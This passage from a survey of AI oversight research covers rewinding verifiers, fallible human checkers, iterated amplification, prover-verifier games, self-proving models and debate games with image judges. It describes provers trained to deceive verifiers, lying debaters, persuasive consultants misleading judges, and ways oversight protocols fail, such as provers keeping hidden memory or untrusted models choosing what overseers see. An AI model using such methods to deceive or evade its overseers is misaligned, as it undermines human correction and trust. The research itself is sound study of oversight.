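1. The prover carries out the computation and records every intermediate value and every oracle answer. It encodes this record with an error-correcting code, which makes any two different records differ in many places, and keeps the result to itself.
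2. The verifier saves the prover's state.
3. The verifier asks for the symbol at one position of the encoded record, notes the reply, and restores the saved state before it asks for another. With a few such questions, and some further messages from the prover that it reads in the same way, it checks that the record is consistent and ends in the claimed output.
4. The verifier picks some of the oracle questions at random, recovers the recorded answers, and puts the same questions to the oracle.

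After each restoration, the prover has no record of the other questions. Its reply can depend only on the saved state and the current question, so it would give exactly one reply for each position. These replies form a fixed list, as if the prover had written them all out in advance.

Suppose the verifier asks how vote 412 went and then how many of votes 401 to 500 were in favour. A prover that remembers the first question can make its second reply consistent with its first. If the verifier rewinds the prover to before the first question, the prover can't do this, and the two replies may contradict each other if its record is inconsistent. Guan and colleagues prove that a verifier that can rewind one prover can check the same claims as a verifier that questions several provers who can't communicate.

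The protocol is no longer sound if the prover has memory outside the snapshot. An AI agent that can write to a file or send a message could carry information from one question to the next. The snapshot also has to include the prover's source of random numbers, because language models usually generate text partly at random.

Where the verifier can enforce these conditions, rewinding takes less computation than cryptography because the prover gets only one attempt, which the verifier observes. A prover that produces a cryptographic proof on its own machine can retry in private until a false proof happens to pass, so designers have to make each attempt extremely unlikely to succeed. Guan and colleagues adapted Flock, a fast cryptographic system for proving that a computer has calculated certain hashes correctly, and their prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster than the original. They also want to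 avoid relying on unproven cryptographic assumptions at a time when AI systems are producing claimed attacks on some of them.

### What the rewinding experiment measured

For their main experiment, Guan and colleagues used a digit classifier like the one that judged the 2018 image debates. The classifier is given six nonzero pixels of a handwritten digit and classifies 59.4% of such random views correctly. As the oracle, it outputs whether a given view looks like a given digit. The computation queries it on many random views of one image and outputs whether more than half of them support the candidate digit.

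They tested 50 images and increased the number of views from 256 (2⁸) to about 67 million (2²⁶). The table gives medians, with times as multiples of the time needed to evaluate all the views directly.

| Views | Oracle queries by the verifier | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ | 76 | 6,976 × | 4,809 × |
| 2¹⁶ | 76 | 46 × | 117 × |
| 2²² | 76 | 1.17 × | 61 × |
| 2²⁶ | 80 | 0.12 × | 59 × |

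Across all sizes, the median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80. At the largest size, the verifier made about 840,000 times fewer queries than direct evaluation, but it ran faster only above about seven million views. The timing comparison puts the protocol at a disadvantage because the experimenters had stored the classifier's answers in advance, and each took well under a nanosecond to look up. If every answer required a person or a large model, the queries would take up most of the running time.

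The number of queries follows from the sampling argument. Guan and colleagues allowed the whole protocol an error of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, and gave half of that to the sampling step. The verifier therefore needs the smallest t for which (1 − ε)ᵗ ≤ 2⁻⁴¹. Taking logarithms gives

t ≥ 41 × ln 2 / −ln(1 − ε).

The numerator is about 28.4. The median ε in the experiment was about 0.31, so the denominator, −ln(0.69), is 0.371 and t is 77. If ε were 0.01, the denominator would be 0.01005 and the verifier would need about 2,800 queries. For small ε, the number of queries is roughly 28.4/ε. A looser target of 1% error reduces the number to 13 when ε is 0.31 and 459 when it is 0.01.

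The low query count partly reflects the choice of images. Guan and colleagues selected the first 50 images for which the 256-view computation gave the right digit with an ε of at least 1/8. An ε of 0.31 means the classifier gave the right digit for at least 81% of an image's views, far above its average of 59.4%.

They could also calculate ε exactly, because they had the classifier's answer to every view. A verifier without those answers has to assume a value, and if that value is too high, it will make too few queries. If it makes 77 queries because it assumes ε is 0.31 but the true value is 0.01, a prover that falsifies just over 1% of the answers escapes detection about 46% of the time.

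Guan and colleagues point out that this task doesn't need a prover, because the verifier could estimate the majority by sampling about as many views as it queries in the protocol. A prover becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses earlier answers to choose later questions, and these majority votes do neither. The experiment also doesn't count the work of saving and restoring the prover, though restoring a real model means copying its state each time. It therefore shows that resource use matches the theory's predictions, but doesn't test whether useful oversight tasks are robust.

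### When the verifier makes mistakes

In these protocols, the oracle's answers come from human judgment and count as correct by definition. The verifier is a program that never makes a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, published in September 2026, instead makes a person the verifier. The person checks one detail of an AI system's claim at a time, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it after enough checks pass.

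The model uses two bounds for each round.

- q is the highest probability that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, whatever the prover replies.
- c is the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly.

A false claim is sure to fail a round only if the person performs the check correctly and the check exposes the error, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). The claim therefore passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), even in the worst case, where every botched check passes. The bounds for successive rounds multiply, even if the prover adapts its replies to the earlier conversation. If q is 0.5 and c is 0.9, the bound is 0.55 for one round, and a false claim gets through five rounds at most about 5% of the time.

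Every extra round also gives a true claim another chance to be rejected. If an honest AI system replies adequately with probability at least a, a true claim survives n rounds with probability at least (ac)ⁿ. The limit on false acceptances therefore sets a minimum number of rounds, and the limit on false rejections sets a maximum. The minimum can exceed the maximum, and then these bounds don't guarantee that any number of rounds will meet both limits.

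The paper works through a case in which an AI system claims to have multiplied two 20 × 20 matrices, A and B, to get C. The reviewer may accept at most 5% of false claims and reject at most 10% of true ones. The reviewer can redo the whole multiplication, which takes 15,600 additions and multiplications, or use a test that Freivalds published in 1977. In the test, the reviewer picks a random column t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct, which takes 2,340 operations. If C is wrong, the two results agree at most half the time, so q is 0.5.

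Zhang, Foster and Sedoc assume that a person with a fixed amount of effort does the full multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time. If the person splits the same effort between five small tests, they do each one correctly slightly over 99% of the time. The AI system is assumed to answer each request adequately 99% of the time. The full multiplication would expose any error if done correctly, but the person's own mistakes could let through 6.2% of false claims, which is above the limit. Five small tests accept at most 3.3% of false claims and at least 91.1% of true ones. Five is the only number of tests that meets both requirements, because four would let through up to 6.5% of false claims and six would lower the guaranteed acceptance rate for true claims below 90%.

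The advantage of small checks depends on these assumed figures. If the full multiplication took half as much mental effort in the paper's model, it would meet both limits, and the person would do it correctly 96.6% of the time.

Splitting the work fails badly in another of the paper's examples. An organiser wants to confirm that a conference schedule with ten sessions has no conflicts, which requires 100 requirements to hold. The organiser checks one requirement at random in each round and makes a mistake 10% of the time. A single conflict may violate only one requirement, so q is 0.99 and the bound per round is 0.991. Reducing false acceptances to 5% takes 332 passed checks, or 1,663 rounds if the organiser spends four rounds in five on follow-up questions that the conversation suggests. The guaranteed chance that a correct schedule passes even 332 checks is 0.9³³², which is practically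 zero. Checking all 100 requirements once would be far better.

Like the contract, the schedule is hard to check because the whole claim depends on a single answer, so ε is below 1%. Setting q to 1 − ε combines the two lines of work, since a random check exposes a lie with probability at least ε. The table shows how the demands on the verifier grow as ε falls. The last two columns assume that the verifier may accept 5% of false claims and must accept 80% of true ones, and that the AI system always replies adequately.

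| Share of answers a liar must falsify (ε) | Checks for an error of 2⁻⁴¹, with no mistakes | Checks for an error of 5% | Mistakes the verifier can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 77 | 9 | 1 in 41 checks |
| 0.10 | 270 | 29 | 1 in 130 checks |
| 0.01 | 2,828 | 299 | 1 in 1,340 checks |

Part of this strictness comes from rejecting a claim at the first failed check. Suppose ε is 0.31 and the verifier makes a mistake in 10% of checks. On average, a true claim then fails at most 10% of its checks, and a false one fails at least 0.9 × 0.31, or 27.9%. If the verifier makes 50 checks and accepts any claim that fails no more than eight, it accepts at least 94% of true claims and at most 4% of false ones.

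But tolerating failures doesn't help when ε is 0.10. The guaranteed failure rate of a false claim is then 9%, while the verifier's mistakes may give a true claim a failure rate of 10%. No number of checks is sure to tell the two apart. More checks can make up for a fallible verifier only if its mistakes make true claims fail less often than false claims are guaranteed to fail.

All of this depends on a trustworthy value for c, which is difficult to obtain. The bound has to hold after every possible conversation and against every prover, including one that gives accurate replies but lays them out so that the person is likely to misread them. An average success rate from a user study would not establish the bound, since a prover could learn which presentations cause mistakes. Zhang and colleagues did not test the model with human reviewers, so the values of c in their examples are assumptions.

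## Small networks trained on algorithmic problems

Theorems about oversight describe the best strategies available to a prover and a verifier, but neural networks get their strategies from training, which may not find a good one even where a theorem shows that one exists. The first experiments on this question used small networks and problems that an ordinary program can solve, so the experimenters could count every error.

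### Learning from pieces

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic problems in 2018. In each one, a network receives a set of facts, such as the links of a graph, and answers questions about them. A short hand-written program takes the place of the human expert, splitting questions and combining replies. The program never has access to all the facts together, but it can look up single facts, and these lookups are always correct.

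| Facts, at full size | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permutation of 64 items | Where does an item end up after k applications? | Apply it k/2 times, then k/2 times more from there | 7,000 |
| 64 assignments such as a := 3 or b := f(c, d) | What is the value of b? | Find the values of c and d, then look up f | 6,000 |
| A value of −1, 0 or 1 for each string of six bits | What is the sum over all strings that fit a pattern with some bits left open? | Set the first open bit to 0, then to 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
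| A graph of 64 vertices and 128 one-way links | How far is it from s to t? | Find the first vertex on the way, then its distance to t, and add one | 24,000 |
| A forest of 64 vertices | What is the root of the tree containing this vertex? | Find a vertex on the way to the root, then ask for that vertex's root | 20,000 |

For the permutation task, the training questions went up to 63 applications, but 64 is a clearer example because it halves evenly. To find where item 5 ends up after 64 applications, the program queries the network for item 5's position after 32. If the output is 17, the program queries the network for item 17's position after another 32 and returns the second output as its answer. The network answers each query in one go. It can do this for 32 applications only if it has already learned from answers that the program put together from two runs of 16, which in turn depend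 on runs of 8, 4 and 2. The program can do two applications itself with two lookups. For an odd number, it adds a lookup at the end, so 63 becomes 31, another 31 and one more.

The graph problem can't be split in half as cleanly, because the program can't determine which vertex comes first on the shortest path. It gets one candidate from the network and a second by querying the network again or picking a random neighbour. If both are valid, it uses the network to estimate how far away each one is and keeps the closer. This slightly improves on the network's current guess without breaking the question into smaller ones, and the improvement is enough to train on.

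Training consists of four processes that run at the same time.

1. The program answers sample questions with the network's help, and the experimenters record every subquestion it asks and every answer it gives.
2. A second network learns from these records to imitate the program.
3. The imitator takes the program's place and, again with the first network's help, answers a far larger number of questions.
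4. The first network learns to give those answers directly, without subquestions.

The experimenters use the imitator because a human expert's time would be expensive. At the start, the first network's replies are random, so the only useful answers are those the program can find from lookups alone, and training builds on these. The experimenters never give the network an answer from the answer key.

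For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained a network on the correct answers by ordinary supervised learning. They published the results as learning curves and wrote that amplification solved all five problems "with at worst a modest slowdown". OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), likewise describes the performance as competitive and gives the aim as matching supervised learning with less information. Only a third of the test questions were at the full size of 64, and another third were at size 8. But according to the paper, the curves reach similar maximum accuracies on the hardest questions alone.

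Amplification took about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning. Each training answer required 3 to 10 calls to both networks, although the experimenters could reuse it about ten times. But supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification used only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations from the program that served as overseer, depending on the problem. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more demonstrations, since imitating a person is harder than imitating a program with a few fixed rules.

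### How errors combine

Amplification can lose accuracy from one level to the next because errors compound. Suppose the network is right 99% of the time on questions of some size, and its errors are independent. An answer to a question twice as large needs two correct replies, so it is right 98% of the time. If the network learns to reproduce those answers exactly, errors included, its accuracy over the next five doublings falls to 96%, 92%, 85%, 72% and 53%. The final figure is 0.99⁶⁴, the same as for 64 independent steps that are each right 99% of the time, although amplification never runs 64 steps in a row. To end at 95% after six doublings, the network would have to start at 99.92%.

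Christiano and colleagues observed both sources of loss. The combined system was slightly less accurate at each level than the network was at the level below, because it needed several correct replies. The network was always less accurate than the combined system it was imitating. One likely reason this didn't ruin the results is that the network kept training on small questions. Half of the training problems had the current maximum size and the rest were mostly smaller. As the network's accuracy on small questions approached 100%, the training answers for large questions improved.

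The training also had some safeguards. The maximum problem size went up only when the network could reproduce at least 85% of the combined system's answers. This rule doesn't require an answer key, but for the same reason it can't detect an error that the network and the combined system share. When replies contradicted each other or didn't lead to an answer, the program answered "?" instead of guessing. In the graph problem, for example, it checked that the starting point had a link to the vertex the network gave as the next step. The replies came from a version of the network averaged over about 1,000 training batches, which seemed to make training more stable in early trials.

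Engineers often deal with unreliable parts by running three copies and taking the majority result. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a chain of 64 such steps is right 98% of the time. But three copies of one network tend to share their mistakes, as human raters can. Even when mistakes are independent, if each copy is wrong 60% of the time on some question, the majority is wrong 65% of the time.

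### A correct program in place of the overseer

The experiments tested whether a network can learn from answers that it helped to produce, while those answers keep changing as the network changes. This could easily have failed, because the network might never have improved on its initial random replies, or its errors might have compounded. The program never splits a question badly, so the experiments leave open whether people could do its job on real tasks.

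The set-up was favourable in two other ways. The experimenters chose the training questions so that every subquestion the program might ask also came up reasonably often as a question in its own right. For a real task, the designer would have to arrange this without knowing what an expert will ask. Every copy of the network also had access to all the facts, so a copy answering a subquestion never lacked information from the original problem.

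Systems that split up real work often don't have this second advantage. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) studied pipelines in which one call to a language model passes its output to the next, and changed only what each stage could see. The pipelines lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy at these handovers, and models released in 2026 still showed the loss.

*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) gives a necessary condition for splitting a problem to work better than solving it directly. Let p be the probability of solving the problem directly, and let r be the probability of both splitting it correctly and merging the partial solutions correctly. If there are w parts and each is solved correctly with probability s, the whole answer is correct with probability r·sʷ. Since s is at most 1, splitting can only help if r is greater than p.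 This condition is not sufficient, because errors in the parts can still make splitting worse. For example, if p is 80%, r is 95%, and there are four parts with s at 95%, splitting gives a correct answer only 77% of the time.

At the start of amplification, the condition is easy to meet because the network can hardly solve anything directly. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about human overseers, whose splits can be inefficient as long as they produce answers somewhat better than one copy could give alone. But p rises as the network improves. Once p exceeds r, the combined answers are worse than the network's own, and imitating them should make the network worse unless the errors are random enough for training to average them out. The overseer's reliability at splitting may therefore limit what amplification can achieve. The 2018 experiments could not show such a limit because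 the program's splits were always correct.

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) includes a test of how well a language model splits problems. Its main experiments used manually verified splits, but it also had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write its own for multi-step questions. In a manual audit, 103 of 120 (85.8%) were valid. The paper takes this as a sign that large models can do without human-written splits. That may be reasonable for a single split, but a problem that divides in two at three successive levels needs seven. If each is valid 85.8% of the time, independently, all seven are valid only 34% of the time.

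*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found this kind of compounding in models that had to infer rules from examples. When a model divided the task wrongly or made a random error solving part of it, each further step of reasoning made the mistake worse, and longer reasoning did harm unless every step was reliable. One remedy was to give the models structured templates for dividing the task, which brings back something like the hand-written program of 2018.

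Splitting a task can also help an overseer without making the answers more accurate. *SheetMind* (2025) describes a system that carries out spreadsheet instructions. Running on GPT-5-mini without a manager to split the instructions, the system completed 55.2% of tasks. Another 33.0% failed silently, meaning that the user got a plausible spreadsheet with wrong contents, and 11.8% failed in ways the user could detect. Adding the manager raised the success rate by only 1.4 points, which could easily be chance, but silent failures fell to 24.9% and detectable ones rose to 18.6%. For someone who can't check the contents, a visible failure is much less dangerous than a wrong spreadsheet that looks finished.

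*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that having humans break down tasks is hard to scale to complex ones, and proposes that a strong model learn to split tasks into parts that a human-level AI can judge. This would relieve the overseer of splitting tasks, but the untrusted model would then decide what the overseer looks at. If the model leaves out the part with the flaw, the overseer can judge every other part correctly and still miss it.

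In the tests of spreadsheets, pipelines and model-written splits, an already trained model divides problems while answering them. It is still an open question whether errors would grow or shrink if a network were trained on the results for many rounds, as in amplification.

### Training a verifier against its prover

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, trained a verifier network alongside a prover network that is sometimes rewarded for deceiving it, whereas nothing in the amplification experiments tries to deceive the overseer. The verifier receives a yes-or-no problem and a message from the prover. Training rewards the verifier for correct answers and the prover whenever the verifier says "yes", even if that answer is wrong. Their incentives therefore align when the right answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no". Neither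 network starts with a rule for what counts as evidence. The aim is for them to learn a way of checking messages that the prover can't cheat.

Whether this can work depends on which side commits first. A side commits by fixing its network's weights, which fixes the network's behaviour on every problem. Anil and colleagues analysed eight versions of the game, which fall into four groups.

| Who commits first | When the problem becomes known | Result |
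|---|---|---|
| The verifier | After the verifier commits | Play settles only on complete and sound ways of checking |
| Neither, since both commit together | After both commit | It can settle on one, but also on a verifier that ignores the prover |
| The prover | After both commit | The prover's messages carry no information |
| Anyone | Before the verifier commits | The verifier gives the answer to that one problem and learns no way of checking |

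The prover-first game fails because of how training scores the prover. The prover's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". Suppose the right answer is "yes" half the time. If the messages carry no information, the verifier's best strategy is to give "yes" a probability of 50% every time, and the prover's average penalty is 0.69. If the messages let the verifier give "yes" 99% for true claims and 1% for false ones, the average penalty rises to 2.31, because the penalty for rejected false claims is so large. A prover that has to fix its behaviour first therefore does best by sending uninformative messages. When the verifier goes first, it can commit to accepting only real evidence, and the prover then gains by supplying that evidence whenever it exists.

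Solving the verifier-first game exactly takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues updated the two networks in alternation on two small problems, then tested whether the verifier had learned a sound rule.

The first is the binary erasure channel, named after a model of a noisy line that sometimes loses a bit. The prover sees a bit and sends one of 16 symbols, and the verifier must infer the bit from the symbol alone. The prover can send "1" only if the bit is 1 and "0" only if the bit is 0, but it can send any other symbol in either case. Receiving "1" therefore proves that the bit is 1, and a sound verifier answers "yes" only when it receives that symbol. Anil and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient descent reaches this outcome when both sides learn together. If the prover leads, it ends up sending only symbols that prove nothing.

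In the second problem, FindThePlus, the verifier has to determine the colour of a 3 × 3 plus sign in an image of 10 × 10 red and blue squares. The verifier can process only part of the image, so it relies on the prover's message to choose which part, though it can ignore the message. After training, the prover sent the position of the plus if it had the colour the prover was arguing for. Otherwise, it sent the position of the patch that looked most like a plus of that colour, and the verifier checked the patch and rejected the claim.

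The verifier could have reached high accuracy during training without learning to check anything, by recognising a habit of its training partner, such as a slightly different style of message when the claim is false. A new prover might not have that habit. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways. They trained the prover further against it, and they also adjusted the numbers in the message directly, without the prover, to get a "yes". For comparison, they ran the same attacks on a verifier whose prover had been trained to always help it find the right answer.

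Both kinds of verifier accepted every true claim, on both problems and under both attacks. On false claims, the adversarially trained verifier scored 1.0 in three of the four tests and 0.99 in the fourth, in which the experimenters directly adjusted the messages for FindThePlus. The collaboratively trained verifier scored 0.0 in all four. The paper's tables label this measure precision, the share of accepted claims that are true. But a verifier that accepts all true claims can't have zero precision if the test includes any, so the scores fit better with specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. The captions also use that term. If the scores are specificity, the attacks got the collaboratively trained verifier to accept every false claim.

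Training a verifier only with an honest partner does not reward it for checking whether messages are true. In the first problem, the two networks might learn to use symbol 7 to mean "the bit is 1". This convention works with an honest prover but fails if a prover sends 7 when the bit is 0.

The result has limits that Anil and colleagues partly acknowledge. The attacks may have missed some false proof that the verifier would accept. Both problems also have short evidence, either one symbol or one small patch of an image, that the verifier can check once it has it. They correspond to the NP row of the complexity table for debate, where one system presents a certificate. The experiments show that a verifier can learn to use such a certificate without being told what it is, but they do not test what happens when the verifier is unable to check the evidence. Later researchers extended the idea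 to language models, and *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studied versions with several provers.

### Networks that prove each answer

A verifier doesn't need to be trained if someone already knows how to check answers to the problem. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) kept the verifier fixed and trained only the prover. Their self-proving model gives an answer and then has to prove to a hand-written checking program that the answer is right. The probability that the program accepts a false answer is small and known, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and has read the program's code.

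A network that is right 99% of the time on average may still be wrong about the question that matters to a user, and the average doesn't show whether it is. With a sound checking program, the user knows whether each answer has passed. Amit and colleagues define a network's verifiability as the share of questions for which it gives an answer that the program accepts. This share depends on which questions people ask, but the program protects against false answers whatever they ask.

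They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 252 and 198 it is 18. The proof is a pair of whole numbers, here 4 and −5, for which

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

The verifier in the experiment uses a simple check and never accepts a wrong answer. It confirms that 18 divides both 252 and 198, then that the equation holds. Every number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 18 and can't be larger. If the network had answered 9, it could not have supplied a valid pair, because every sum of multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18. An answer of 36 would have failed the division check.

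The network had 6.3 million parameters, tiny compared with language models, and was trained on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. The test used 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Correct answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, followed by rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Correct answers with proofs and the steps that lead to them | 98.6% | 96.0% |

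In the second row, the network answered 98.8% of the questions correctly but could prove only 60.3%. The verifier rejected the other 39.7%, and about 97% of those rejected answers were right. Soundness was perfect, but completeness was poor because the network had learned to calculate the divisor far better than to find the two multipliers. An overseer who insists on proof will therefore reject some correct answers, and how many depends on how well the prover can prove them.

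Rewarding the network for accepted proofs raised verifiability from about 40% to 79.3% in one run, but this took four million training steps. The network also had to be able to prove some answers beforehand, since a network with no accepted proofs gets no rewards to learn from. The two multipliers come from Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides with remainder. Including the first few stages of the algorithm in the training examples worked much better than rewards and took only 100,000 training steps. The networks also proved some answers that needed more stages than the examples had shown, so they had not simply learned to copy out the algorithm.

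Longer proofs are likely to be harder to learn. Amit and colleagues prove that the number of examples sufficient for training grows with the square of the length of the prover's messages, so a proof twice as long may need four times as many examples. The theorem assumes a smoother training problem than real networks have, so it is only a rough guide to how many examples they need.

The method's main limit is that someone has to write a checking program for each kind of question and prove that it is sound. In these experiments, each kind also needed its own network. A programmer can write the check for a greatest common divisor in a few lines, but nobody knows how to write one for questions that depend on human judgment.

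### Whether algorithmic problems need oversight

Self-proving models raise an objection to this whole family of testbeds. Success on these problems might be very weak evidence that debate and amplification would work in the cases for which researchers developed them. Fast algorithms exist for all five of the 2018 problems and for the greatest common divisor. A strong system that has learned such an algorithm can give it to the overseer with a formal proof that the algorithm is always correct. The overseer can then check the proof by computer and run the algorithm without the system, so debate and amplification are unnecessary.

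OpenAI anticipated part of this in 2018, describing the algorithms as ones that "we pretend we don't know". The experimenters wanted to find out whether a network could learn a procedure from its pieces, so they withheld the direct solution from training and used it only to measure the result. Whether somebody else already knows the procedure doesn't affect that question. If amplification had failed with perfect splits and perfect lookups, there would have been little reason to expect it to work with a human expert, who has neither. Its success is weaker evidence, because it removes only one reason for doubt.

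The objection also leaves out problems that have a correct algorithm nobody can run. For example, a program can find out which player can force a win in a board game by trying every possible line of play. Proving this program correct is easy, but on a large board it would not finish in the lifetime of the universe. Debate could still help there, as in the Go example, but the experimenter couldn't compute the ground truth either. A testbed based on such problems has to use instances small enough for the experimenter's computer to solve but too large for a judge with much less time or skill.

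The need for an exact definition of success is the objection's strongest point. A formal proof can show that an answer meets a written specification, and "the shortest route from s to t" is a complete specification. But Christiano and colleagues ultimately had in mind using amplification for tasks such as comparing two designs for a public transport system. An expert might split that comparison into questions about usefulness, cost and risk, and then into narrower ones, such as how much disruption the construction will cause. Someone still has to decide how many months of disruption a shorter commute is worth, and no proof can settle that. In the 2018 experiments, by contrast, combining the replies never took more than a lookup, a comparison or a sum.

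## Image games in which the judge sees only a few pixels

Nobody has specified exactly what makes a scribble a 4 and not a 9, so no system can formally prove that an image shows a 4. People can still label such images, so the experimenter has the ground truth. Image recognition therefore avoids the main objection to algorithmic testbeds. The experimenter can also easily create a capability gap by showing the prover the whole image and the judge only a few pixels.

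### The 2018 digit debate

Irving and colleagues built a game of this kind from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. AI systems were then weaker than people at most tasks, so debaters that could reason better than their judge were hard to find. As a substitute for better reasoning, the experiment gave the debaters more information than the judge.

The judge was a small neural network that learned to name digits from four or six pixels drawn at random from the inked part of each image. It recognised 48.2% of new digits from four random pixels and 59.4% from six.

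Two agents see the whole digit. One has to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. They take turns revealing an inked pixel, and although they can't misreport a pixel, they can choose which ones the judge sees. After the last pixel, the judge gives every digit a score, and the agent whose digit scores higher wins. Each agent is an untrained search program that tries 10,000 continuations before every move and looks up the judge's scores at the end of each one.

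Irving and colleagues ran the game with and without a commitment from the liar. With commitment, the liar names its false digit before the first pixel appears. It may name whichever digit works best, so the honest agent wins an image only if it can beat all nine lies in separate games. Without commitment, the liar wins whenever the judge gives any wrong digit the top score.

| | Four pixels | Six pixels |
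|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Honest side wins, no commitment | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Honest side wins, liar commits first | 85.2% | 88.9% |

Most of the gain depends on the liar committing to a digit. Suppose the image shows a 7 and the liar has called it a 1. The honest agent can reveal the left end of the top bar, where a 1 has no ink. A liar that hasn't committed can respond by steering the judge towards a 5, which also has a top bar, so the honest agent has to rule out all nine other digits with the same few pixels.

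Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The judge was particularly easy to convince that a 5 was an 8. The rules probably caused this, because they let agents reveal only inked pixels. Otherwise, an honest agent could have refuted the lie by revealing a blank pixel where an 8 has ink.

Irving and colleagues also built a website on which people could play a similar game with photographs. Two debaters discuss a picture of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see, and each may reveal only one pixel per debate. A single reveal is useful because debaters can also state the colours of pixels they don't reveal. If a statement is false, the opponent can reveal that pixel and win, so an opponent who leaves it hidden in effect accepts the statement. Lying was extremely difficult in informal games, but there are no published win rates.

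In the digit experiment, debate did far better than random pixels, but random pixels are a weak baseline. A single agent that picks the best pixels for its own answer might do just as well, and the 2018 experiment did not include this consultancy baseline. Its judge had also been trained only on random pixels, so it treated the debaters' pixels as if they were random too. Irving and colleagues deliberately did not train the judge on debates, because training it together with the agents would require the right answers during the game, and debate is supposed to work without them.

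### The 2026 redesign

A redesign published in 2026 adds a consultancy baseline, judges that learn from the protocol itself, and agents of adjustable strength. It divides each image into 36 cells, shows the judge four of them, and blacks out the rest. Each choice of four cells is called a mask, and there are 58,905 possible masks.

The images came from MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles). Each collection has ten classes, so guessing is right 10% of the time. Each also has a "whitened" version, making six variants in all. In the whitened versions, all ten classes have the same average image and the same correlations between pixels. A classifier that only adds up weighted pixel values then does no better than chance, so the judge has to recognise more complex patterns.

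In consultancy, one agent names a class and reveals four cells to support it. In debate, the first debater names a class, and each debater reveals two cells. In the two-turn version, the first debater reveals both of its cells before the opponent replies. In the four-turn version, they alternate one cell at a time. The first debater's payoff is the probability that the judge gives to its class, which the opponent tries to minimize.

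The players choose their cells by minimax. For each pair of cells it could open with, the first debater finds the opponent's most damaging reply, then picks the pair with the highest payoff after that reply. It does this for every class and names the class with the highest guaranteed payoff. There are 630 opening pairs and 561 replies to each, so a computer can search all 353,430 combinations.

Unlike in 2018, nobody assigns the true answer to an agent. The agents see the whole image, but they name whichever class will score best with the judge. Answer accuracy therefore measures how often the judge's scoring makes the true class the winning choice.

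The experimenters also checked whether four cells could be enough for the judge. For each image, they picked the mask that made the judge most confident in the answer of a stronger classifier that had seen the whole image. The judge was then almost as accurate as the stronger classifier, with 99.2% for both on MNIST. This shows that four cells can persuade the judge of the right answer, but it is an optimistic upper limit on the judge's accuracy, because another of the 58,905 masks may persuade it of a wrong one.

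### Quantilizers as a dial on strength

The experimenters varied the agents' strength using quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed as a safer alternative to systems that maximise a score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and whose score doesn't account for the harm of causing a crash. The harder the system maximises its score, the more this omission matters.

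A quantilizer ranks actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of those a trusted source, such as a person, might produce. If q is 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted source, so the expected harm is at most 100 times as large. A smaller q gives better scores but a weaker guarantee. A comment on *explained simply quantilizers* points out that best-of-N selection, which is common with language models, is simpler and almost as good.

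In the image game, the trusted source is a uniformly random choice of cells. A consultant at full strength shows the most convincing mask. At 1% strength it shows one of the 589 most convincing masks, chosen at random, and at zero strength it may show any mask. In debate, both players likewise choose at random among their top few moves.

The randomness applies only to the cells. The agent still names the class with the best expected score, because a random class would usually be wrong. At zero strength, this is the class with the highest average judge score over all 58,905 masks. Averaging cancels out many of the judge's errors, so on MNIST this class is right 93.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the same judge given one random mask.

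The dial models weaker agents only roughly, because each player chooses its own moves partly at random but predicts exactly how random all later moves will be. A weak human player would also misjudge the rest of the game.

### Results with a frozen judge

The judge learns from random masks and then stays fixed while the agents search for whatever convinces it. The table shows answer accuracy for agents at full strength, next to two figures for the judge without selected evidence. Results for two-turn and four-turn debate differed by at most 0.3 points.

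| Images | One random mask | Average over all masks | Consultancy | Two-turn debate | Strong classifier, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% | 99.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% | 90.5% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
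| CIFAR10, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

Accuracy under consultancy starts at the average over all masks and falls as the consultant gets stronger. The total drop ranges from 3.1 points on MNIST to 22.8 points on whitened MNIST. On whitened FashionMNIST, the strongest consultant's answers are less accurate than the judge's guess from one random mask.

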